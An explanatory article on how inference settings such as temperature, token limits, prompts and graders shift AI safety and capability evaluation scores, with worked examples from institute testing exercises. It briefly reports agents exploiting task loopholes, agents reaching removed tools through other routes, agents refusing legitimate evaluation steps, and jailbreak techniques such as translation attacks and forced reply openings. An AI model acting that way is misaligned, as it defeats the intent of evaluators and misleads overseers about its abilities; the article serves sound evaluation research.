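# How inference settings distort AI safety evaluations

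## How a model's weights become an evaluation score

A safety evaluation tests how a large language model behaves in situations where it could do harm. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, grade its replies and publish a score. For harmful requests, the usual score is the refusal rate, the share of them the model declines. Researchers distinguish capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software, from propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do, such as refuse, flatter or deceive.

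Reports usually attach an evaluation score to a model's name, which stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. But someone has to run the weights to produce text, and that involves dozens of choices. The inference configuration is everything about how someone runs a model, apart from its weights and the test questions, that can change its output. The configuration matters enough that three government institutes testing the same model got scores about five points apart. A configuration artifact is a difference that comes from the configuration but that readers mistake for a fact about the model.

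### From the script to the endpoint

Suppose a test contains 400 harmful requests, including one for a phishing email that imitates a bank. The evaluator runs the test with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software. Its reference page, *Options*, lists more than thirty settings just for generating replies.

The script first puts a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, operator or evaluator, in front of the request (the setting is `system-message`). A chat template then wraps everything in markers that show the model where the instructions end and the user's turn begins. Both the system prompt and the template can contain text that the evaluator didn't write. For example, Llama's template includes a date, which *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) had to hold constant to keep its runs comparable.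 In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the client software added a no-thinking instruction to every system message for a Qwen model, so the comparison condition without a safety prompt still had a system message.

The request now goes to a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it through an API. An endpoint is one provider's running copy of one model. Many evaluators use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers or models, and some settings may not reach the provider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found a provider that did not receive the correct reasoning setting from the router, so three supposedly different levels of reasoning performed the same.

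At the endpoint, serving software loads the weights, often after quantization, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. A developer may test a model at full precision and ship a 4-bit copy, and only testing can show whether the copy refuses the same requests. Evaluators who use a commercial endpoint usually can't set the precision and can only choose a provider. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments that collaborate on AI testing, warns that quantization, software bugs and wrong templates can degrade a served model in ways that aggregate results hardly show. It recommends a small trial run and a comparison with the developer's published scores.

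### Temperature and the choice of each token

The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token from them. Temperature is the setting that makes this draw more random when raised. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T the temperature, the probability of token i is, in the form that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give it:

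pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the softmax function applied to the logits divided by T. Suppose only three tokens could open the reply to the phishing request: "Sorry" with a logit of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "Dear" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Sorry" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Dear" |
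| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

If the first word alone determined whether the model refused, the same weights would refuse this request 87%, 67% or 51% of the time. This is a simplification, though researchers do test how easily a model stops refusing by forcing the first few tokens of its reply. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software instead picks the most likely token every time, and the refusal rate on this request becomes 100%. Even then, repeated runs can differ, because providers process many customers' requests in batches and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the computed probabilities.

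Two more settings trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group grows when the model is unsure. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) argues for this flexibility because a constant k admits inappropriate tokens in some contexts and produces bland text in others. With T = 1 and p = 0.9, "Dear" drops out of the example and "Sorry" rises to 0.73. An evaluator who leaves these settings blank gets the provider's defaults, as happened in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation*, where the script set the temperature to 0.2 but didn't set top-p or top-k. The researchers also didn't record the provider's quantization or exact model revision, so nobody can reconstruct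 the full configuration.

### Reasoning, stopping and grading

Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, often hidden from the user. Reasoning effort (`reasoning-effort`) influences how many tokens a model uses for this. The reasoning and the answer usually share one response limit (`max-tokens`), the maximum number of tokens the model may produce in one reply. If the reasoning uses up that limit, the model never gets to its answer. Cutting off a reply or task because it reached its limit is called truncation. Agents, which work through many replies and tool calls, also have a task budget (`token-limit`), the total number of tokens they may use over the task. They run inside a scaffold, the software that splits up tasks, supplies tools and passes on prompts.

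A stop sequence (`stop-seqs`), a string that halts generation as soon as it appears, can also end replies early. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one whose official stop sequence was a line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its opening reasoning, so the benchmark recorded empty replies. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens for the reasoning to finish and removing the reasoning before grading together raised the score by 85.9 percentage points.

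A program must then find and classify the remaining text. Some graders search for phrases typical of refusals. That method fails in the 4-bit quantization experiments because the researchers force the opening words of the reply, which is the part these graders search. Other graders are language models. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a small Llama model to sort replies into six kinds, including refusal, compliance and a request for clarification. One human rater checked 105 of the final labels and agreed with 72. Most disagreements concerned safe help, meaning limited assistance or a harmless alternative, where a refusal is hard to tell from an answer.

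The evaluator then calculates a rate, which also requires choosing how to count blank or unreadable responses. Suppose the model refuses 280 of the 400 requests, complies with 80 and returns 40 blanks. The refusal rate is 70% if blanks count as non-refusals, 78% if the evaluator drops them and 80% if the grader counts them as refusals. The differences can be far larger in real evaluations. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct. Its score was 100% under the benchmark's rule, which excluded unreadable answers, but 0.2% when all the questions were counted.

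### The score as a function

All this fits into one expression, S(model, configuration, test). The test includes the questions, the grader and the rule for counting, since these act on the output without changing it. For a refusal rate on n requests,

S(m, c, t) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(m, c)

where rᵢ is the probability that model m, run under configuration c, gives a reply to request i that the grader marks as a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, likewise write a reply as a function of the prompt and the configuration, and leave the configuration out of the notation only when they consider a single one. Published benchmarks are less careful. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone.

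The claim "Model m refuses 70% of harmful requests" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the configuration c or is accompanied by evidence that S barely changes across the configurations people could reasonably use. How much change is acceptable depends on the claim. If one model leads another by four points, but an ordinary change of prompt moves either score by seven, the lead describes the models only under the configuration tested.

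A comparison between scores can hold even when the scores themselves change. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models lost some of their resistance to harmful requests after training on another model's outputs. The researchers repeated the tests without the chat template and still found a loss, but of a different size. This is good evidence that resistance fell, but poor evidence for any particular figure. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings across their benchmarks, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. This shows that a ranking can depend on choices that most readers never see. It doesn't show how far a refusal rate would move, because they also changed prompts and scoring, and their benchmarks test knowledge and analysis.

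### Noise, bias and real dependence

Two runs of a test can disagree for three quite different reasons.

The simplest is random noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a measured score into two parts. With n questions and K sampled replies to each,

Var(score) = (V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between questions, some being harder than others, and W is the average variance between replies to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Extra replies per question shrink only W. In Miller's worked example, going from one reply to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra questions shrink both. For a refusal rate of 70% on 400 requests, with one reply to each, the standard error is about 2.3 points and the 95%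 interval runs 4.5 points either way. Small tests are noisier still. Epoch AI ran one model with several prompts and temperatures on a science benchmark of 198 questions and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. Doing so removes the variation between replies, but it also means that a request the model would otherwise refuse two times in three is always refused. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, this changes the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Taking more samples would reduce the original noise, but it would not reduce this error.

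That second kind of error is systematic bias. The line break that emptied Qwen3.6's replies would have emptied them in every repeated run, and more runs would have narrowed the error bars around the wrong score. Resampling the questions cannot expose the bias either. Berriche and colleagues resampled them 5,000 times, and every shift of three ranks or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. To find the bias, the evaluator has to read the replies, or change the suspect setting and rerun the test.

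The remaining possibility is that S really does differ between configurations, and then nobody has made an error. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt, and borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory to describe the results. One, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The other, the criterion c (no relation to the configuration c above), measures its general reluctance to refuse. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve,

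d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average criterion of 0.302, and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553. All 13 models moved in the same direction. The effect on d′ was much smaller and varied from model to model. With d′ held at 2.37, close to the study's average, the first criterion corresponds to refusing 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and the second to refusing 74% and 4%. So a sentence or two of instruction can change the refusal rate on harmful requests by about seven points while barely changing how well the model tells them from harmless ones. An operator who deploys the stricter prompt does have a system that refuses more, so the higher rate is an artifact only if someone attributes it to the weights.

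The same gap can be bias or a real effect of the inference settings, depending on which model the claim is about. If a provider's 4-bit copy refuses less than the original, a test of that copy understates the refusal rate of the developer's full-precision model but accurately describes what the provider's customers are using.

### Why the direction of an error matters

A blank reply contains no phishing email, so a careless grader files it under refusals. A blank reply in a hacking test contains no working attack, so the model scores zero. One fault has made the model look safer in the first test and less able in the second, and both results are reassuring. (On harmless requests the same fault makes the model look overcautious.)

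In capability evaluations, configuration faults mostly lower the score. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may only show that the token limit was too low or the scaffold too crude. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accordingly treats avoidable under-elicitation, the failure to draw out an ability that the model has, as a measurement failure. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, it recommends labelling the score as a lower bound. Errors that raise the score tend to come from the test itself. The evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after its reviewers excluded successes that exploited loopholes. Still, the rule for an evaluator worried about missing a danger is to give the model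 the best conditions a capable user could provide.

Propensity evaluations have no such rule, because a refusal rate is a frequency under particular conditions and no setting is the "best" one for measuring it. Testing with the prompt that yields the most refusals overstates the safety of a product that ships without that prompt, and a developer who relies on the result may leave out a filter that the product needs. Testing with the harshest attack an expert can devise gives a worst case, which is the right test of a safeguard against experts but a poor estimate of behavior in ordinary use. The natural choice is the configuration that people will use, but a model with open weights runs under hundreds of configurations, and the evaluator knows few of them. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity, and NAAIMES puts such tests outside the scope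 of its guidance.

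## Three government institutes get different scores from one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B as a trial run for joint government testing. Their network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now NAAIMES, was about to hold its first meeting. They chose public benchmarks that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about the testing process and not about Llama. Their experts met weekly and wrote down settings such as the temperature and the limit on output length. All three ran GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) gives these scores:

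| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | SQuAD2.0 prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

### A maths test with a faulty setup

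The three institutes seemed to test the model on GSM8K in the same way. Each put eight worked examples before every question (eight-shot prompting) and had the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The US and Singapore institutes even used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points.

To find out why, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each program extracted the answer from the reply and how many tokens the model had for its reasoning. After debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three in five of the errors first attributed to the model came from the test setup.

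Either fault can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. A GSM8K grader has to find one number in several lines of working. A strict grader accepts only a number in the prescribed format, while a flexible one takes the last number it finds. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the same replies from the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B scored 82.3% with flexible extraction and 79.7% with strict matching. A reply truncated during its reasoning has no final answer to extract. The institutes didn't publish how many of Singapore's 6.3 points came from each fault.

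Comparing Singapore's first result with published scores could have revealed the problem earlier. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had reported 96.8% for the same model, also with eight-shot chain-of-thought prompting. It reported 95.1% for the 70B version, so Singapore's first result would have put the largest Llama behind a model about a sixth of its size. New or secret tests of dangerous capabilities have no published scores to compare against, so having a second team run the same test may be the only way to notice such a problem.

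The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points. Their margins of error match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, which makes the gap about two standard errors if the runs were independent. But both runs used the same questions, so they probably shared some noise, which makes the gap harder to dismiss as chance. The UK seems to have used different worked examples, which might explain the gap, but the institutes didn't report testing this.

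### A reading test with three prompts

SQuAD2.0 tests a model with questions about a passage, including some that the passage can't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes' scores differed by 9.4 points, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompts affected the scores, and the US institute had spent extra time optimising its own.

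NAAIMES now advises that scoring rules should always match across the models or runs in a comparison. It allows prompts and inference settings to differ if the aim is to find out the best a model can do. A different prompt may therefore be a legitimate choice, but an inconsistent answer parser is always a fault.

The scoring method helps explain why prompts matter so much here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

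F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and SQuAD2.0 computes it from the words that the reply shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Duke William" and the model replies "It was Duke William of Normandy", recall is 1 but precision is only 2/6, so a correct answer scores 0.5. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible could therefore raise the score without any improvement in reading. The institutes didn't publish their instructions, so it's unclear how much of the US lead came from this.

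The table only partly shows which settings caused the score differences. In the published settings, Singapore and the UK differed only in the number of examples, so four examples added about 4.2 points. The US and the UK differed in both written reasoning and instructions, and separating the effects of these two factors on the 9.4-point gap would require another run that changes only one of them. The error margins don't cover variation between prompts, since another reasonable prompt produced 73.3, far outside "82.7 ± 0.3". The institutes' remedy was to report a range of results across prompting strategies.

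Optimising a prompt can fit it too closely to the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES recommends tuning the prompt on part of the question set, typically 70–80%, and reporting results only on questions held back from tuning.

The US also ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap between English and languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The network suggested repeating the test with examples in each language.

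### Changing one setting at a time

The network's third joint exercise, in 2025, was more systematic. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The other, led by the UK, tested AI agents on hacking tasks to find out which settings affect the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string, or flag, by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. Intercode has 79 challenges, which proved much easier.

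In the baseline configuration, each agent had ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a task budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and Bash (a command-line language). The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Variations |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 |
| Task budget | 5 million tokens |
| Prompt | Two versions with added reasoning instructions |
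| Tools | No Python tool, or no Bash tools |

The institutes ran the prompt variations at a temperature of 1.0, so they compared them with a separate baseline at that temperature. Otherwise both the prompt and the temperature would have differed.

Repeated attempts were essential. On Intercode, Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 tasks, solving each in some of its ten attempts and failing it in others. Model F had mixed results on 45. A single attempt at any of those tasks could have been a success or a failure. The uncertainty in the overall success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

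### Reaching a limit without needing more

Model E solved only about a tenth of its Cybench attempts. It used up its whole token budget in about 81% of the failed runs, so roughly 290 of 400 attempts ended at the limit. When the institutes doubled the budget to 5 million tokens, the success rate barely changed, which suggests that the smaller budget had not lowered the score much.

They also estimated how the agents would have done with smaller budgets, without running them again. Let yᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let uᵢ be the number of tokens it used. The estimated success rate at budget B, over N attempts, is

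Ŝ(B) = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ · 1[uᵢ ≤ B]

where the last factor is 1 if the attempt used no more than B tokens and 0 otherwise. The curves flattened before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a later study of security agents, favours this kind of estimate because it compares each completed run with itself. It does assume that an agent would work the same way on a smaller budget, which may be false if the agent can see how many tokens it has left. It also can't estimate anything beyond the original budget, which is why the institutes needed real runs at 5 million tokens.

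The transcripts suggest why the extra tokens didn't help. In 55% of Model E's attempts, the text of at least one reasoning step overlapped with the previous step by more than 75%, compared with 4% of Model F's attempts. Model E also made the same tool call three or more times in a row in 29% of attempts, compared with 12% for Model F. When Model F failed, it was more likely to stop early. It reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs, and it gave up in about 40% of its failures. The share of failures that end at the limit therefore partly measures how persistent an agent is, and is poor evidence that the agent needed a larger budget.

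The result also applies only to these two models. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in later tests, newer models did solve more tasks with much larger budgets. Evaluators have to plot success against budget for each new generation of models and set the limit beyond the point where the curve flattens.

### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Higher temperatures hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, even though it tried far more distinct tool calls. A statistical analysis of all the variations together also found a significant decline for Model E and none for Model F. (The exercise's published conclusions, including UK AISI's summary, have the two letters the wrong way round. The detailed analyses consistently name Model E.)

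Model E's greater sensitivity to temperature may come from its sampling settings rather than its weights. It ran with a top-p of 1 and no top-k, so it could draw any token in its vocabulary. Model F had a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, which remove most of the unlikely tokens before the draw.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the right next token has a logit 15 higher than each of 50,000 wrong ones. Without trimming, the softmax formula gives a 1.5% chance of drawing a wrong token at a temperature of 1, and 9.8% at 1.15. With a top-k of 64, only 63 wrong tokens remain, and the chance at 1.15 drops to about one in 7,000. An agent may write many thousands of tokens during a task, and one wrong token can break a command.

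So Model F may have been protected by its settings, its weights or both. The institutes suspected the settings, but they didn't test this by running each model with the other's top-p and top-k. The result for Model E on its own is sounder, because its other settings stayed the same as the temperature rose. Model E does worse at high temperatures when no setting limits the candidate tokens.

In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, Korea's institute tested another agent at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each. It found no significant difference in the rate of acceptable behavior. This is some evidence that temperature doesn't affect that agent's average behavior within this range, but little evidence about other agents or higher temperatures.

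### When a stable score hides a change

The prompts and tools had no statistically significant effect in the combined analysis, but the raw scores mostly fell. Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one of the new prompts and 62.8% with the other. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% with the same prompts. With only two alternative prompts and two models, the exercise couldn't rule out effects of a few points.

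Removing a tool did not stop agents from using Python or Bash. Both remained installed on the agent's virtual machine, and the prompt still listed the missing tool as available. The agents soon found that they could start Python from Bash, or run Bash commands from a Python script. But these workarounds used far more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

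A budget of 2.5 million tokens left a lot of room for this. With a much smaller budget, removing the same tool might have cut the success rate sharply. Evaluators can't detect such an interaction between settings by changing one at a time, so those who suspect one have to test the settings in combination.

### Reading the failed runs

The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". The institutes blamed this error for four failures in ten attempts. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of failed attempts by Model F and 13% of those by Model E.

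Those percentages need the same caution as the 81% of failures at the token limit. An agent can run into a missing file and then fail for another reason, and the institutes noted that a more capable model could probably have worked around many of the faults. Fixing the environment and rerunning the affected tasks would show how many failures the faults caused.

Models can also score low because they refuse parts of a task, which matters directly for safety. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cybench evaluation with the same budget and number of attempts, where performance was unexpectedly low. The researchers read the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined some key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so refusal explained part of the apparent lack of ability. A search for words such as "sorry"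 and "dangerous" missed some refusals, so the researchers built a classifier with a language model and checked it against human labels.

They recommend sampling transcripts that hit a token limit or contain tool errors, as well as successes that took suspiciously few steps. Reviewing these transcripts requires complete records, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing instructions, actions or outcomes as the most common obstacle. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs of the model and any model that grades it, along with the settings and the exact code version.

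## Answers cut off by a token limit

One of the two faults behind Singapore's low maths score was the number of tokens the model had for its reasoning. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how far that setting alone can move a score. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small model with open weights, on the same maths benchmark, GSM8K, and changed nothing but the response limit:

| Response limit (tokens) | Truncated replies | Score |
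| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Someone who saw only the run at 256 tokens would think the model got half of primary-school maths wrong.

Models that reason before they answer need an even higher limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them in every reply, leaving none for an answer. The model still scored 8.4%, presumably because some of the unfinished reasoning happened to contain the right number. According to Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), this commonly happens when an evaluator copies the limit from a test of models that answer directly, where it was high enough.

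### How truncation lowers a score

Let r be the truncation rate, the share of replies that hit the limit, and let a and b be the scores on finished and truncated replies. Then

score = (1 − r)·a + r·b

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B in thinking mode in *The Coupling Tax*, again on GSM8K, with a limit of 512 tokens. The model finished 37.4% of its replies and got 99.0% of those right. The grader searched the unfinished replies for anything that looked like an answer, used the last number if it found nothing, and marked 31.8% of them correct. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, matching the measured score. If the limit had cut off only 40% of the replies, with the same a and b, the score would have been 0.6 × 99.0% + 0.4 × 31.8% = 72.1%. With thinking turned off, the model scored 93.1% under the same limit.

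Rearranging the formula gives score = a − r·(a − b), so r·(a − b) is the gap between the reported score and the score on finished replies. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports the truncation rate and the difference between a and b for each model and task. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, the limit cut off 48.5% of attempts at one task. The pass rate for those attempts was 45 percentage points lower than for the rest, so the gap was about 22 points. On another task, raising the limit to 24,287 tokens reduced the truncation rate from 95.7% to 8.1%.

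A model wouldn't necessarily gain those 22 points with a higher token limit. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so accuracy on finished replies falls as more of them finish. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, thinking mode caught up with direct answers only at 2,048 tokens, which puts its score at around 93%, well below the 99.0% on replies that finished within 512 tokens.

Scores on truncated replies also vary a lot between models. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fraction of the tokens they normally use on competition maths. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems, compared with 53% when the researchers told it to answer without reasoning. Grok 4.1 still solved 80–90% with 30% of its usual tokens.

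### Blank replies in a harm test

In a harm test, the token limit can cut off a reply before it reaches the harmful content that the grader is checking for. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 40. The refusals are short, so they all finish. Half of the compliant replies are cut off before any harmful content appears, and the grader marks those 20 as safe. The measured compliance rate is then 20%, when the true rate is 40%.

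Leaving out the truncated replies barely helps, because every reply that the limit cut off was compliant. The remaining 80 replies include 20 compliant ones, or 25%.

With another grader, the same blank reply can make the model look more dangerous. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) discards the reasoning and grades only the final answer, in two ways. The first method searches for typical refusal phrases. A blank answer contains none, so it counts as a failure to refuse. The second uses Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of requests that get a "safe" label. A blank answer contains nothing unsafe, so it would probably raise this score.

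Graders can disagree widely about replies that are neither refusals nor harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a phrase search and 2.7% according to a model that judged the content. The paper didn't study truncation, but blank replies would cause the same disagreement between these two graders.

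One remedy is to label unfinished replies separately. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) used a judge that could mark each reply as a refusal, as compliance or as unfinished. On 100 harmless prompts, the original model refused five and ran out of tokens on 21. Counting the unfinished replies as refusals would have raised the reported refusal rate from 5% to 26%.

*ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose a safe option over a harmful but effective one, treats a missing choice as an error. This mattered for one model. Gemini with a cap on its thinking failed to choose in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% without the cap. The researchers think the cap was the likely cause and advise caution with that model's results. If they had counted a missing choice as declining to do harm, the capped version could have looked much safer than it was. (A provider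 can also return blank answers for reasons of its own, as happened with DeepSeek R1.)

### HarmBench's standard length

Safety researchers ran into the problem before reasoning models existed. In 2024 papers on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, used at least nine different test setups. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, proposed a common one, with 510 harmful behaviors. They define the attack success rate for a behavior y as

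ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's reply when it generates T tokens, and c is 1 if the grader finds the behavior in the reply and 0 otherwise. Earlier papers had chosen different values of T, often without attaching any importance to it. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T could change the success rate by up to 30% when the grader searched for refusal phrases. One likely reason is that a longer reply has more chances to include such a phrase.

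They set the token limit at 512 for every model and replaced the phrase search with a version of Llama 2 trained to classify replies. This classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the phrase search. Its criteria exclude vague or very short instances of a harmful behavior. This exclusion makes sense for complete replies, but a harmful reply cut off after its opening sentence would count as a failed attack.

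A standard token limit makes results comparable if all the models can finish their replies within it, which was a reasonable assumption for the chat models of 2024. But with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode finished only 37.4% of its replies to primary-school maths questions, and Nie and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7%. Harmful requests may take less reasoning than maths, but an evaluator who reuses this 2024 limit on a reasoning model would still have to check how many replies finish.

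### Rankings at seven token limits

Truncation would matter less if it lowered every model's score by the same amount. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested this with four open-weight models, three benchmarks and seven response limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs at temperature zero. They counted truncated replies as wrong. These are some of their scores on GSM8K:

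| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 62.4% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7% | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Qwen rises from last place to second when the token limit is raised, because it writes long reasoning before its answers. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the smallest model ranked first at a limit of 512 tokens with a score of 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. At that limit, the benchmark mostly measured which models wrote briefly enough to finish their answers.

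Even the highest limit, 4,096 tokens, cut off 59.7% of Qwen's answers on GPQA, compared with 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's.

A fault other than truncation could also have affected these rankings. Meta had reported 95.1% on GSM8K for an earlier 70B Llama, so 77.6% is suspiciously low for its successor, which had plenty of room with a 4,096-token limit. The grader looked for a number after four hash signs, so Llama may have lost points for formatting its answers differently. If so, some of GPT-OSS's lead reflects how well it followed the format.

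A limit can also reverse a comparison between languages. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, gave small Qwen3.5 models the same 30 competition problems in English and Turkish, with 64 attempts at each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. With thinking off, the models solved 91.7% of the English problems at least once and 88.3% of the Turkish ones. With thinking on, they solved 40.0% in English and 85.0% in Turkish. The English score fell so far because 86.7% of the English attempts hit the limit, compared with 39.9% of the Turkish ones. When the researchers raised the limit for English to 65,536 tokens, the models solved 96.7% of the problems.

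### Scoring only the finished replies

An evaluator who finds many truncated replies may be tempted to drop them. Guedes de Souza and Panisson show what this does by scoring each benchmark in three ways:

- on all the questions, with truncated replies counted as wrong
- on the questions that the model in question finished
- on the questions that all four models finished

Scoring each model on its own finished replies favours models that finish only the easy questions. Using only the questions that all four models finished makes the comparison fair, but it leaves a small and unusually easy test. On GPQA with a 4,096-token limit, only 71 of the 198 questions remained. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% on those and 51.0% on the full set, although it rarely hit the limit. Most of that difference must come from dropping the hard questions, where Qwen ran out of tokens.

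GPT-OSS also led Qwen on those 71 questions, so its lead on GPQA wasn't just an effect of truncation. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS led across all the questions with 71.0%, but Qwen led with 86.7% on the questions that every model finished. The researchers call the GPT-OSS lead on MATH-500 a truncation artifact. The result across all the questions is still the relevant one for a company that plans to cap replies at 4,096 tokens.

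Evaluators who can't rerun a test can report lower and upper bounds on the score by counting all the truncated replies as wrong, then counting them all as right. For Qwen on GPQA, the bounds would be almost 60 points apart, so the run provides little evidence of what Qwen could do with a higher token limit.

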